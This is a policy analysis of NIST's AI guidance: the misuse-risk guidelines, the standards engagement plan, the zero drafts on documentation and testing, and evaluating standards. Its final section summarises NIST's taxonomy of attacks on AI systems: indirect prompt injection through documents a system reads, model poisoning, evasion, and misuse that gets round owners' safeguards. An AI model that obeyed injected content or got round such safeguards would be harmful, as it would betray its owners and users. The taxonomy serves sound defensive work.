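NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits the changes to comments from more than 70 experts. The Institute added appendices on measuring misuse risk and on applying the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks. It put more weight on marginal risk, adapted the advice for developers who release their weights openly, and added suggestions for others in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores.

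The January 2025 second draft also differs from the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) in ways that NIST's summary does not mention. In July 2024 the Institute asked each developer to define a level of risk it considered unacceptable for every threat profile. In January 2025 it asked developers only to consider their risk tolerance when matching safeguards to capabilities. The first draft advised companies to deploy a model only if they had adequately managed the risk, and otherwise to modify, delay or cancel the deployment. The second draft does not mention cancelling. It also treats a red team's independence from the developer as one factor in choosing the team, rather than a requirement.

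I think the first draft was better on thresholds, which the second dropped. When a company writes down a threshold in advance, outsiders can hold it to that threshold, and its own staff can cite it when a launch date is near. There is a case for dropping thresholds, because nobody can yet measure most of these risks well enough to say when a model crosses one. The second draft improved on the first elsewhere, for example by opening the reporting channels to the public as well as to employees and contractors.

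### The main comments

Some of the ideas in AI 800-1 predate both drafts. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) asked NIST to recommend threat modelling, incident response plans and realistic simulation of well-resourced attackers. All three appear in AI 800-1 in some form. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues also wanted outside evaluators to have enough access, independence, expertise and resources. The second draft is weaker than the first on independence.

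Industry groups mostly worried that NIST was asking for more than the science could support. SIIA, a software trade association, wanted it to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed, and to allow for differences between models. The second draft partly meets this request by saying that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current methods. The AI Alliance says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

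In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for a mechanism to track misuse after deployment. It also warned that when several AI systems work together, misuse of one can spread to the others. That risk looks more serious now that companies run large teams of agents.

The second round drew responses from civil liberties, biosecurity and security policy groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025). The Center for AI Policy welcomed the supply-chain advice and the added detail on timing in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

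### Whether NIST finished it

NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order, and took comments until 15 March. In March 2026 the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page still listed only that draft. This alone is weak evidence that AI 800-1 was still a draft, because NIST had not updated the page since January 2025. But a March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) also describes it as a draft, and as an active project in August 2025.

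The accurate citation is therefore "NIST AI 800-1 2pd, January 2025". A company may find it useful as a checklist but should not present it as final NIST guidance.

### What lapsed and what people can still rely on

The revocation ended the order's deadlines, including any for follow-up work still due. It also removed the instruction to make companies report red-team results and ended a plan for agencies to turn safety guidelines based on the Risk Management Framework into requirements for critical infrastructure. Biden had asked officials to take steps towards this, so the framework might have become compulsory in some industries.

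A private contract gets its force from the agreement between the parties, so if a hospital's 2024 contract requires a supplier to follow SP 800-218A, the supplier must still do so. A clause requiring compliance with "guidance under Executive Order 14110" is riskier, because the parties may disagree about whether the clause still has any effect. Naming the document, version and date avoids that dispute.

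State legislators can also give a NIST document legal effect. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile (AI 600-1) or another recognised framework. Because the Act refers to the "latest version", a NIST revision could change what a company in Texas needs to do to qualify, whereas a contract that names the July 2024 text would stay the same.

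Companies can keep similar practices in their own policies, whatever happens to the NIST draft. Ee and colleagues noted in February 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies on dangerous capabilities, and the Institute issued AI 800-1 only later. A company policy that resembles the draft is therefore not evidence that the company adopted NIST's advice. Companies can also change their own policies, so a customer who depends on a safeguard should put it in the contract.

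## Taking part in international AI standards work

Executive Order 14110 also led to a guide for people who want to help write AI standards. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5, 2024) ranks the topics that need standards and suggests what companies, researchers, civil society groups and federal agencies could do about them. NIST received 57 comments on its draft, and ANSI (2024) coordinated a response for the standards community.

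NIST reissued *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* in April 2025, three months after Trump revoked the order behind it. The new edition, AI 100-5e2025, is the one to cite. It describes its changes as minor editorial updates (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025).

### What NIST wants from AI standards

NIST wants AI standards to be scientifically sound and easy to adopt, to reflect the needs of people around the world, and to come from an open process based on consensus. It also hopes that working on them will strengthen ties between countries.

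A standard written before the science can support it may turn out to be useless or even incoherent, and one written too late is little better because firms will already have built their products another way. For fast-moving topics, NIST suggests starting with a guideline or technical report, which takes less time and needs less agreement, and turning it into a standard later.

NIST also prefers standards that specify a result to ones that prescribe a method. For example, a standard might limit how far a hiring tool's error rates may differ between groups and let the developer decide how to meet that limit. But such a limit only works if everyone measures the errors the same way, and much of AI has no agreed measurements. Many current standards therefore describe processes, such as how a company should organise its risk management. By June 2024, SC 42, the main international committee on AI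 standards, had published 28 documents and was drafting 33. Only 3 of the published documents and 4 of the drafts focused on measurement.

### Which topics to work on

NIST sorted topics into three groups by asking how widely people recognise the need for a standard, how much international involvement would improve it, how much difference speed would make, and whether the science is good enough. It answered these questions by judgment, without giving scores.

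The top group contains eight topics that are urgent and at least partly ready. Most of them also have parts that need more research.

| Urgent topic | Ready, or nearly so | Needs more research |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Terms for newer ideas, such as fine-tuning and open models | None named |
| Testing methods and metrics | General methods, such as showing that a test measures what it should; tests for bias | Some red-teaming methods; effects on people in realistic settings; how well safeguards work |
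| Origins of digital content | Metadata that records where content came from | Watermarks; detection of AI-generated content |
| Risk management | Processes for a whole organisation | How to set and apply a risk tolerance |
| Security and privacy | Defences against attacks specific to AI | None named |
| Transparency between firms | Information that developers pass to the firms using their systems | Reports from users back to developers |
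| Training data | Data quality, formats and tracking of changes | None named |
| Incident response | What counts as an incident, and how to share reports | Which plans suit which incidents |

The middle group covers measurement of the resources AI models consume, conformity assessment, and datasets for testing. The last two mostly have to wait for other standards, because conformity assessment needs an existing standard to check against, and people must agree on what to test before they can choose test data.

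The third group of topics needs basic research. It covers how to explain and interpret AI outputs, how to combine people and AI systems so they make good decisions together, and how to measure the performance of AI hardware. The plan's executive summary leaves out hardware, so the full list is safer to use.

A testing company that can spare one expert would probably do the most good working on measurement methods, where the need is urgent and there are few projects. A university group that studies explainability should probably publish experiments instead of proposing a standard, since researchers have not yet established which explanations help whom.

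Firms that sell in Europe have another reason to work in SC 42. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally references one of these standards, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. Outsiders sometimes have limited access to that work, but CEN and CENELEC have adopted some of SC 42's texts.

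NIST still used the three groups of topics in March 2026. Their largest omission is AI agents. In 2024, NIST observed that AI products mostly worked without shared interfaces, so standards tended to follow the technology. Agents that must interact with one another may need common rules much earlier. Schlenoff (2026) noted in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* that no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

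### What the government was supposed to do

NIST listed 21 high-priority actions for the US government and suggested agencies to lead each one. The table groups the main ones and gives the evidence of progress up to November 2026.

| Action | Suggested leads | Evidence of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Assign experts and money to standards projects | NIST, Homeland Security, Food and Drug Administration | NIST is active; none found for the others |
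| Direct research towards the priority topics | NIST, National Science Foundation (NSF) and four others | NIST is active; none found for the others |
| Do research with other countries before standards begin | NSF, NIST | Some joint work on testing |
| Coordinate between agencies | NIST, Homeland Security | Working group still exists |
| Consult companies and civil society | NIST | Continuing |
| Promote international standards through diplomacy | State, Commerce and others | A new instruction in 2025; no results found |
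| Encourage federally funded researchers to take part | NSF, NIST | None found |
| Translate important documents | NIST, State | None found |
| Use foreign aid to train and support participants abroad | State, USAID and others | None found |

The progress report to the President was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order. NIST had separately announced an implementation plan for the 180 days before that date. It does not appear to have published either document, although a report to the President need not be public. NIST did send Congress a progress report after an earlier standards plan from 2019.

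**Staff in standards bodies.** In March 2026, NIST listed 15 projects or series to which it contributes, nearly all in SC 42 and its joint working groups. They cover subjects such as terminology, performance metrics, reliability and the security of AI systems. NIST also provides the editor for a standard data format for reporting AI incidents. Most of this work matches the plan's urgent topics. One exception is a framework for teams of people and machines, which is close to a topic NIST thought needed basic research.

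Two parts of a series on testing AI cover red-teaming, although NIST thought in 2024 that some red-teaming methods might need more study before they were standardised. Either the science has improved since then or the committee has decided to go ahead without more study. NIST's list omits staff numbers and hours, so it does not show whether the agency has increased its effort since 2024.

**Research before standards.** NIST has compared its Risk Management Framework with other frameworks and standards, and is testing how well software detects AI-generated content. It is also preparing zero drafts on two of the four topics it first proposed. These projects fit the plan, which also gave research tasks to the NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Energy, Defense, and Health and Human Services. There is no evidence that any of these other agencies changed its research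 priorities as a result.

NIST's *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter*, updated on 18 November 2026, requires the federal working group on AI standards to meet at least three times a year. Agencies use the group to share their positions on draft standards, and NIST is its secretariat. The group existed before the plan, so its continued existence is not evidence that the plan had an effect.

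CAISI's joint study with the UK's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of shared research, though it was about testing models rather than drafting a standard. Under the July 2025 Action Plan, the State and Commerce Departments are to use the country's position in standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. This continues the diplomatic work but changes its purpose, since the 2024 plan put more weight on finding common ground and involving low- and middle-income countries.

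**Smaller participants.** NIST has made it easier to give it feedback. It invited the public to a webinar on AI standards, and it takes comments by email and at listening sessions that other organisations arrange. Its AI Consortium, which according to Schlenoff had received 200 new applications by July 2026, also advises it. None of this reduces the cost of joining a committee. USAID, which was supposed to help support participants from abroad, stopped running foreign aid programmes in July 2025.

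Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology described an obstacle besides money at a May 2026 event covered by GovCIO Media. She said discussions often became so focused on technical processes that other professionals could not see how their work fitted in.

### Testing whether standards have any effect

It is hard to know how much of this activity would have happened without the plan. The effects of standards themselves are also hard to measure. NIST acknowledged that most SDOs do not track what happens after they publish a standard, and that sales and downloads are poor measures of use.

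Economist Julia Lane has proposed evaluating AI standards development with methods that researchers use to evaluate social programmes, but nobody had yet used the approach on AI standards. Lane wrote the paper, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026, NIST GCR 26-069), under an agreement with NIST, and it does not necessarily represent the agency's views.

Lane starts with a "theory of change", an explicit account of how a standard is supposed to achieve its purpose. It has five stages:

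1. Inputs are the resources that go into the standard, such as experts' time and existing research.
2. Activities are the drafting, consultation and voting.
3. Outputs are the published standards.
4. Outcomes are what people do differently, above all whether they adopt the standard.
5. Goals are the final benefits, such as faster innovation, lower costs or more trustworthy systems.

An SDO controls only the first three stages, so it can hold many meetings and publish many documents without achieving anything. "If you just ask for standards, you're going to get a lot of standards," Lane says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, "but that doesn't mean they'll be adopted".

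The evaluator also has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the standard or with a different one. Suppose hospitals that adopt a standard for matching patient records cut their error rate from 10 to 6 percent, while other hospitals go from 9 to 7 percent. The adopters improved by 4 percentage points and the others by 2, so the estimated effect of the standard is the difference, 2 points. Economists call this method difference in differences.

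The estimate is only right if both groups would have improved equally without the standard. That is doubtful for voluntary standards, because the hospitals that adopt one may be better run and already improving faster. Firms also often follow several standards at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one.

#### The data it would need

Evaluators would need data on each stage from both adopters and a comparison group, ideally starting before the standard comes out. Lane suggests estimating adoption from purchases, downloads, citations, surveys and checks of whether companies' published material matches the standard. Numbers of certified products or accredited laboratories could also help. Each measure has weaknesses. For example, a company can download a standard and ignore it, or falsely claim in a survey to follow it.

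The final benefits may take a long time to appear. Agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to produce a return on investment, and an AI standard could be obsolete by then. Lane therefore expects evaluators to concentrate on early outcomes. Lane also recommends independent evaluators, which makes sense because an SDO has an interest in finding that its standards work.

#### One chain from standard to result

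In one of Lane's hypothetical examples, an SDO publishes a standard for keeping data secure when AI is used to link records from different agencies. US law protects students' records, so a state may be reluctant to link them to records of what former students earn. The evaluator would first count how many more states or local agencies link their records because the standard reassures them.

The evaluator would next check whether those agencies produce better information about the jobs and pay that follow from different courses. (Lane calls this information an output, although in the general model the output is the standard.) The evaluator would then count the students and parents who use the information to make choices. The final measure is whether workers earn more or have the skills employers need.

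The chain can break at any step. A state might link its records but publish nothing, or publish figures that no student reads. Checking each step can reveal such a failure even when too many other things affect wages for anyone to detect the standard's effect. This seems the most useful part of the proposal, because an SDO could do it without a full evaluation.

Only the earlier version, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024), includes a real case. The U.S. Green Building Council created the LEED standard for environmentally friendly buildings to transform the market. It trained certified professionals and ran a successful annual conference. But when it reviewed its performance in 2016, it found that LEED had reached only 1 percent of American buildings, and it considered extending the standard to more kinds of building. The review measured adoption but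 did not estimate how those buildings would have performed without LEED.

NIST had approved the 2024 version for release as a public draft, AI 100-7, but the 2026 text came out as a contractor report. Lane replaced most references to bias with "systematic errors" and removed references to marginalised groups. One possible measure of success, the share of minority workers with higher wages, now refers to an unspecified "subset" of workers instead. Evaluators can still study minority workers, but the text no longer suggests it.

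Both versions also state that consensus standards developed with their users "inevitably" increase innovation and trust, which assumes the answer to the question Lane wants to test.

### Openness and dominance

NIST's language about standards has changed since 2024. Its 2024 plan called for standards that do not favour particular nations. By 2026, Schlenoff, who heads NIST's AI standards division, described one of its goals as "positioning the U.S. to dominate" in AI technical standards. He listed that plan under this goal, and in the same presentation called NIST a "neutral convener".

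The 2024 plan also aimed at American leadership and competitiveness, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. NIST's procedures have not become noticeably more closed. The agency still invites public comments and works mainly through an international committee, where its staff need other countries' agreement.

There is more conflict over whom the government helps. Training foreign participants and translating documents would make standards more representative, but would also strengthen delegations that might disagree with the United States. These are among the actions with no evidence of progress. That may be because the original order lapsed and the aid agency closed, rather than because of the new policy, but an administration seeking dominance has little incentive to revive them.

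Talk of dominance is also hard to reconcile with NIST's 2024 argument that a standard will be widely adopted only if people see it as neutral. It is unknown whether such talk has lost NIST any support, because its list of projects does not show what positions its staff took or how other delegations responded.

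## Starting a standard with a zero draft

NIST's zero drafts are preliminary texts that it offers to standards development organizations (SDOs). NIST hopes they will give people who cannot afford to join a standards committee a say before the committee starts work. According to CADE's *NIST launches AI standards ‘Zero Drafts’ pilot project*, NIST introduced the idea at a symposium in September 2024 and launched a pilot in March 2025.

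With the pilot, NIST is trying to meet conflicting demands for faster standards and wider participation. If it works, the most predictable objections to the text will have been raised and considered before the committee receives it.

### From topic to committee

The process has five steps:

1. **Topic.** NIST offers topics that have enough research behind them and asks which to take first. ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development* (2025) lists the original four: documentation, testing, a map of AI concepts and terms, and ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content. NIST chose documentation and testing, and may return to the others if it extends the pilot.
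2. **Outline.** NIST publishes a proposed direction and structure. It took comments on the testing outline until 12 September 2025 and on the documentation outline until 17 October.
3. **Draft.** NIST turns the outline into a full text. It released the documentation draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September.
4. **Revision.** NIST revises the text, more than once if necessary. On its project page, NIST called the next version of the documentation draft "possibly final".
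5. **Submission.** NIST sends the result to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a new project, SC 42 decides whether to accept it.

People can comment in any form, from a bulleted list to a marked-up copy. In 2026 NIST asked commenters who write with AI assistants to say so and to contribute more than the assistant could have on its own.

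SC 42 votes on whether to accept a proposal. One of its ballots, on another project, ran for 12 weeks, from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. The proposal form, ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), warns that poorly justified proposals risk rejection. Once SC 42 accepts a project, its members can change any part of the text through their usual consensus process, and NIST expects them to make changes.

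NIST has slightly changed how it describes its role after submission. In 2025 it said it would have no more influence than a typical contributor. In July 2026 it said it expected to "contribute heavily", though still as one voice among many.

### How a zero draft differs from a guideline

A final NIST guideline is a finished text that NIST maintains. NIST will also publish a final version of a zero draft, but it expects to stop maintaining the text after that because the committee takes over. The eventual standard may differ from NIST's version, so a contract should specify which of the two applies.

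NIST also writes zero drafts in the language of international standards. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The wording creates no legal duty, but a company can't truthfully claim to conform unless it meets every requirement.

### The documentation draft

People who download a dataset or model need to know what it is, where it came from and what it is good for. Developers already publish this information, but in many formats, which makes their products hard to compare. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026; NIST AI 300-1 ipd) proposes common templates.

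The templates cover public documentation, even for datasets and models that are not themselves public. They have nine kinds of field between them:

| Field | Contents | Dataset | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Name, version and whatever else singles it out | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Applications it was designed for, and perhaps known unsuitable ones | Optional | Optional |
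| Usage rights and restrictions | Terms for using, sharing and changing it | Optional | Optional |
| Composition and provenance | What the data are, and who collected and processed them, when and how | Recommended | Not included |
| Design | The model's structure, inputs and outputs | Not included | Optional |
| Training | Training methods, settings and data | Not included | Optional |
| Evaluation | Evidence of quality and fitness for use | Optional | Optional |
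| Maintenance and monitoring | Who updates it, how they handle problems, and when they will retire it | Optional | Optional |
| Governance | Policies and practices the provider followed | Recommended | Recommended |

The usage rights field, which covers what other people may do with the product, is easy to confuse with the governance field, which covers what the provider did when making it. The training field overlaps with the dataset template, because a developer who describes training data should use that template or link to a document that uses it.

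A provider can add its own fields, but three rules apply to the fields in the template. Every required field must be present. Each field present must contain information that fits its description, and nothing irrelevant. If information that belongs in a field appears anywhere in the document, the document must include that field, and the field must contain the information or refer to it.

Identification is the only required field, so a document could conform to the base template while disclosing almost nothing else. The templates are deliberately lenient because they have to suit every industry and kind of model. This also fits what the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wanted, as it praised the flexibility of the model template in the earlier outline and asked NIST to be less prescriptive.

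#### The default profiles

More demanding rules go into profiles, which anybody can write to adapt a template to a particular setting. A profile may add fields or make optional ones compulsory, but it may not relax the base template. For example, a profile for medical data would probably require a privacy policy.

Amironesei and Dunietz supply two default profiles with dozens of detailed entries. These are some of the most important:

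| Entry | Dataset | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Required | Required |
| Version number of the documentation | Required | Required |
| Product version and release date | Required if outsiders have access | Recommended if outsiders have access |
| Licence | Required if outsiders have access under specific terms | Required if outsiders have access under specific terms |
| Known personal information | Required if there is any | Not included |
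| Evidence that it suits its purpose | Required if it has a defined purpose | Recommended |
| Analysis of risks and impacts | Required if someone has publicly traced harm to this or a similar dataset | Recommended if someone has publicly traced harm to this or a similar model |

The model profile is weaker than the dataset profile, and Amironesei and Dunietz don't explain why. A company whose model has caused well-documented harm could omit any analysis of the model's risks and still truthfully claim to conform. It is hard to see why a dataset should face a stricter rule than the model people use. Customers and certifiers can fix this for themselves by treating the recommended entries as required.

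The draft is also unfinished in smaller ways. Its introduction is missing. The model profile refers to a field 1.8.1 that does not exist, so it is safer to cite fields by name than by number.

#### Advice on the process

The rest of the draft is advice on producing good documentation. Organisations should start early and have the specialists who did each piece of work describe it, while a "documentarian" coordinates them. Organisations should also publish versions that both people and software can read, and ask readers whether the documentation is useful.

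Some of these goals conflict. A longer document gives readers more information but is harder to read and keep current, and details that help a customer judge a model may also help an attacker. Amironesei and Dunietz let each organisation decide how to balance these goals. They also make accuracy a recommendation ("should") rather than a requirement ("shall"), which seems too weak because having a false document is worse than having no document.

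### An invented model

Readers of the earlier outline asked NIST for concrete examples, but the draft has no completed template. The table therefore uses a hypothetical example, a small company's model called Blightspot that recognises diseases in photographs of tomato leaves. It compares useful template entries with vague ones and applies the draft's rules to the vague ones.

| Field | Useful entry | Vague entry | Does the vague entry conform? |
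|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Blightspot 2.1, a 22-million-parameter image classifier, released 4 May 2026; support ends December 2028; documentation version 3 | "Our latest plant-health model" | No. Readers cannot tell which model it is |
| Intended use | Sorts phone photos of tomato leaves into healthy, early blight, late blight and other; unsuitable for other crops | "Transforming the future of farming" | No. It names no application |
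| Usage rights and restrictions | Free for research; commercial users need a paid licence; link to full terms | "Terms apply" | Not to the default profile, which requires the licence text or a link |
| Design | A neural network that takes one colour image and gives a probability for each of four categories | "State-of-the-art AI" | No. It describes neither structure, inputs nor outputs |
| Training | 48,000 photos from 31 greenhouses, 2023 to 2025, labelled by two plant pathologists; link to the dataset's documentation | "A large, diverse dataset" | Probably, though it is nearly useless |
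| Evaluation | Detected 91 percent of late blight cases in 2,000 photos from six greenhouses not used in training, but only 74 percent in dim light | "Thoroughly tested" | No. It offers no evidence |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Retrained every winter; growers report errors to a named address | "We monitor performance" | Probably, though it does not say how |
| Governance | Follows ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation; head of data checked this document on 28 April 2026 | "We take responsibility seriously" | No. It names no practice |

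The company could fix most of these failures by deleting the field. The rules prohibit "thoroughly tested" but allow the company to omit any mention of evaluation, so the base template discourages empty claims more than it encourages disclosure. But the company could not claim 91 percent detection in its description and leave out the evaluation field, because the result belongs in that field.

The company would need a separate document for the photographs. Under the default dataset profile, it would have to identify the collection, explain what the collection contains and how it was built, and report how the company checked that the photos suit the task. If some photos show identifiable greenhouse workers, the company must disclose that the dataset contains personal information. It should list the sources or, if there are too many to name, at least describe the kinds of places the photos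 came from.

Growers would probably use Blightspot through a phone app that rejects blurred pictures and recommends a fungicide. The templates do not cover the app, because Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as only its architecture and parameters. The model's documentation could therefore be complete and accurate even if the app's advice led a grower to spray the wrong chemical.

CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the Center's objection that many of AI's most serious risks come from the way components interact. The Center also pointed to several research frameworks for documenting whole systems. NIST had acknowledged in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) that many people wanted system documentation, but said that researchers had studied this less and that it would be a natural later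 extension. NIST also says it has found no principled way to include some components, such as filters on a chatbot's output, without including the whole system. That is a reasonable ground for a narrow first standard, but buyers will still have to ask for system documentation separately.

### The testing outline

NIST's other zero draft concerns testing, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. People in AI use these four words inconsistently, which makes it hard to know what a supplier has done when it says it "validated" a product. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) proposes definitions that mostly follow existing international standards:

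| Term | Meaning | Blightspot example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Judging how far something meets defined criteria, by a clear and documented method; covers the other three | A buyer compares Blightspot with two rival products |
| Verification | Evaluating whether a system meets its specification | The developer confirms that it answers within two seconds, as the contract demands |
| Validation | Evaluating whether a system meets the needs of a particular use | A cooperative checks whether it helps staff catch blight early in its own greenhouses |
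| Testing | Measuring defined characteristics by a strict, repeatable procedure | The developer scores its answers on 2,000 labelled photos |

Testing is a method, while verification and validation are purposes, so the same test can serve both. Interviews with growers can contribute to an evaluation but are not tests. Blightspot could pass verification and fail validation if it answers quickly but staff take photos too dark for it to read.

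The proposed standard has five clauses and two appendices. The first three clauses set its scope, references and terms. The fourth explains the concepts and the limits of testing AI, and the fifth covers what an organisation needs before it can evaluate well. One appendix will work through practical cases, and the other will catalogue current methods.

#### What evaluators can and cannot establish

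Much of the fourth clause concerns why AI is hard to evaluate. Engineers often check a complicated machine by testing its parts and then how they fit together. This works less well for AI because a large model's behaviour is hard to predict from its parts, and its training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. Each firm in the supply chain also has only some of the relevant information, since the developer knows the model but not how customers will use it, while customers know how they will use it but not the model itself. At the event GovCIO Media covered, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly said that developers probably know how to measure systems better than many organisations that deploy them.

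Evaluators can often give only probabilities, and their results can go out of date as the system or its surroundings change. Some contested ethical aims may never be fully testable. NIST wants reports to explain what the evaluators could not measure, how uncertain the results are and how far they apply elsewhere.

It is also difficult to turn a broad aim into something measurable. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants a secure system but tests only the model. Its tests could produce repeatable results and still miss a weakness in the surrounding infrastructure. In measurement terms, the results would be reliable but not valid, because they would not measure the security of the whole system.

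Organisations can sometimes avoid this by leaving a concept broad. For instance, they could survey users about their satisfaction instead of reducing it to figures that software can collect. Surveys capture more of what people mean by satisfaction, but they cost more and give less precise answers. NIST plans to include advice in the fifth clause on making such choices within a limited budget and on giving assessors enough resources and independence.

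#### A narrower aim than at the start

When NIST launched the pilot, it called this topic "methods and metrics" for testing. The proposed standard will help people plan an evaluation and describe it consistently, but it will not prescribe particular methods, because NIST thinks they are changing too fast. It won't specify how many photos Blightspot's maker should use or what detection rate to report. The shortage of measurement standards that NIST identified in AI 100-5, its 2024 plan, will mostly remain. NIST's separate draft guideline, AI 800-2, is more specific about automated benchmark tests.

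By early December 2026, nearly 15 months after comments closed, NIST had apparently still not published the draft text. In August it published a separate draft with a similar name, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2 ipd, 2026), and comments on that draft closed on 6 October.

### Whether the method works

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that NIST had submitted a zero draft to an SDO, or that any SDO had accepted one. The case for the method therefore rests on what it is expected to achieve.

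A zero draft is meant to save time because a committee should agree sooner if it starts with a complete and well-argued text. Dunietz's slides on the project, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, put submission "at an advanced stage", after the rounds of public comment. But the consultation takes time too. NIST took 16 months to go from the launch to its first draft, and the committee's work comes on top of that. The method saves time only if it shortens the committee stage by more than it adds beforehand, and nobody can measure that yet.

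The argument for wider input is stronger, because commenting on a draft takes far fewer resources than joining a committee. Smaller organisations may also benefit from the finished text, since ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that the templates could help those without the resources to design their own. But commenters have no vote if SC 42 deletes text they supported.

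Critics could also object that a zero draft lets a government agency frame what is supposed to be a private process. NIST picks the topic, decides which comments to accept and writes the first version, and a committee may find it easier to amend that version than to start again. This power can matter, as when NIST left out whole systems despite considerable demand to include them.

NIST replies that private-sector committees decide whether to take up the text and what happens to it afterward. It openly calls zero drafts "NIST proposals", even though they reflect other people's comments. American business does not seem worried. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce described NIST's work in bringing government and industry together on such texts as essential. Foreign members of SC 42 may be warier, given NIST's talk of dominance, but they can vote against the text.

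A committee might also reject a draft, and NIST does not promise otherwise. Some of the work would still be useful, since NIST already invites organisations to try the documentation templates and report what they learn. But a rejected draft could end up as a guideline that nobody maintains.

Duplication is a more immediate problem. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Machine learning (ML) model description framework* (2024) is a proposal within SC 42 for a common way to describe and document machine-learning models. Its ballot opened on 20 November 2024, four months before NIST launched the pilot. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged NIST to build on ISO/IEC 42001 and on model cards, the short public summaries that many developers already publish.

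NIST says it adjusted both topics to minimise overlap with existing projects. NIST (2025) described the testing outline as an overarching framework that would fit with current and future ISO/IEC testing standards, which is plausible because the outline avoids specific methods. The claim is less convincing for documentation, because the model template covers much the same ground as the SC 42 proposal. Amironesei and Dunietz's draft has an annex for its relationship to other ISO/IEC standards, but the annex is still empty.

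## Classifying attacks on AI systems

To test whether an AI system is secure, a company first has to specify which attacks it is testing for. "Hacking the chatbot" could mean tricking it into explaining how to make a weapon, stealing the records it learned from, or making it too slow to use, and each needs a different defence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies and numbers these attacks and describes the known defences. The report, NIST AI 100-2e2025, is the current final edition.

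Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn statistical patterns from data. It doesn't cover accidental errors, or attacks such as stealing the password to the server a model runs on, which belong to ordinary cybersecurity. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

### The five dimensions

The first dimension is whether the system is predictive or generative. Predictive AI, such as a spam filter, sorts or estimates things. NIST treats agents built on language models as generative systems, even though they also take actions.

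Attacks also differ by the stage of the life cycle at which they occur. An attacker can target a model during training or after deployment. With generative AI, one company often trains a general-purpose model and many others build products on it, so an attack on the original model can affect all of them.

The third dimension is the attacker's goal, which NIST defines by the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate:

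- Availability: other people can no longer use the system reliably.
- Integrity: the system does what the attacker wants instead of its job.
- Privacy: the system reveals restricted information. This includes secrets about the model itself, which other security taxonomies would usually put under confidentiality.
- Misuse: the attacker gets round restrictions that the system's owner set to prevent harm to others. NIST uses this goal only for generative AI.

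The fourth dimension is what the attacker is able to do.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Type of system |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Add or change some of the training examples | Both |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Both |
| Query access | Send inputs and see the outputs | Both |
| Resource control | Change documents or web pages that the system will read | Generative |
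| Testing data control | Alter the inputs that a deployed model has to judge | Predictive |
| Source code control | Change the learning algorithm or the software libraries it uses | Predictive |
| Label limit | Change training examples but not their labels | Predictive |

The last entry is a restriction on the attacker. It matters because in some systems outsiders can submit examples but someone else labels them, as when an antivirus service collects suspicious files.

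The fifth dimension is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Testers often assume full knowledge, though few real attackers have it, because a defence that withstands a white-box attacker should also withstand attackers who know less.

Each class of attack also has an index number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015 whether the attacker's goal is availability, integrity or privacy, so a threat report should state the goal as well. Model poisoning appears in the index three times, as NISTAML.011, .026 and .051. Supply-chain attacks have their own heading alongside the four goals, although compromising a supplier is a way to achieve one of those goals.

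### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have caused a road-sign classifier to mislabel signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Real attackers can succeed with cruder methods. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple techniques such as cropping and blurring images.

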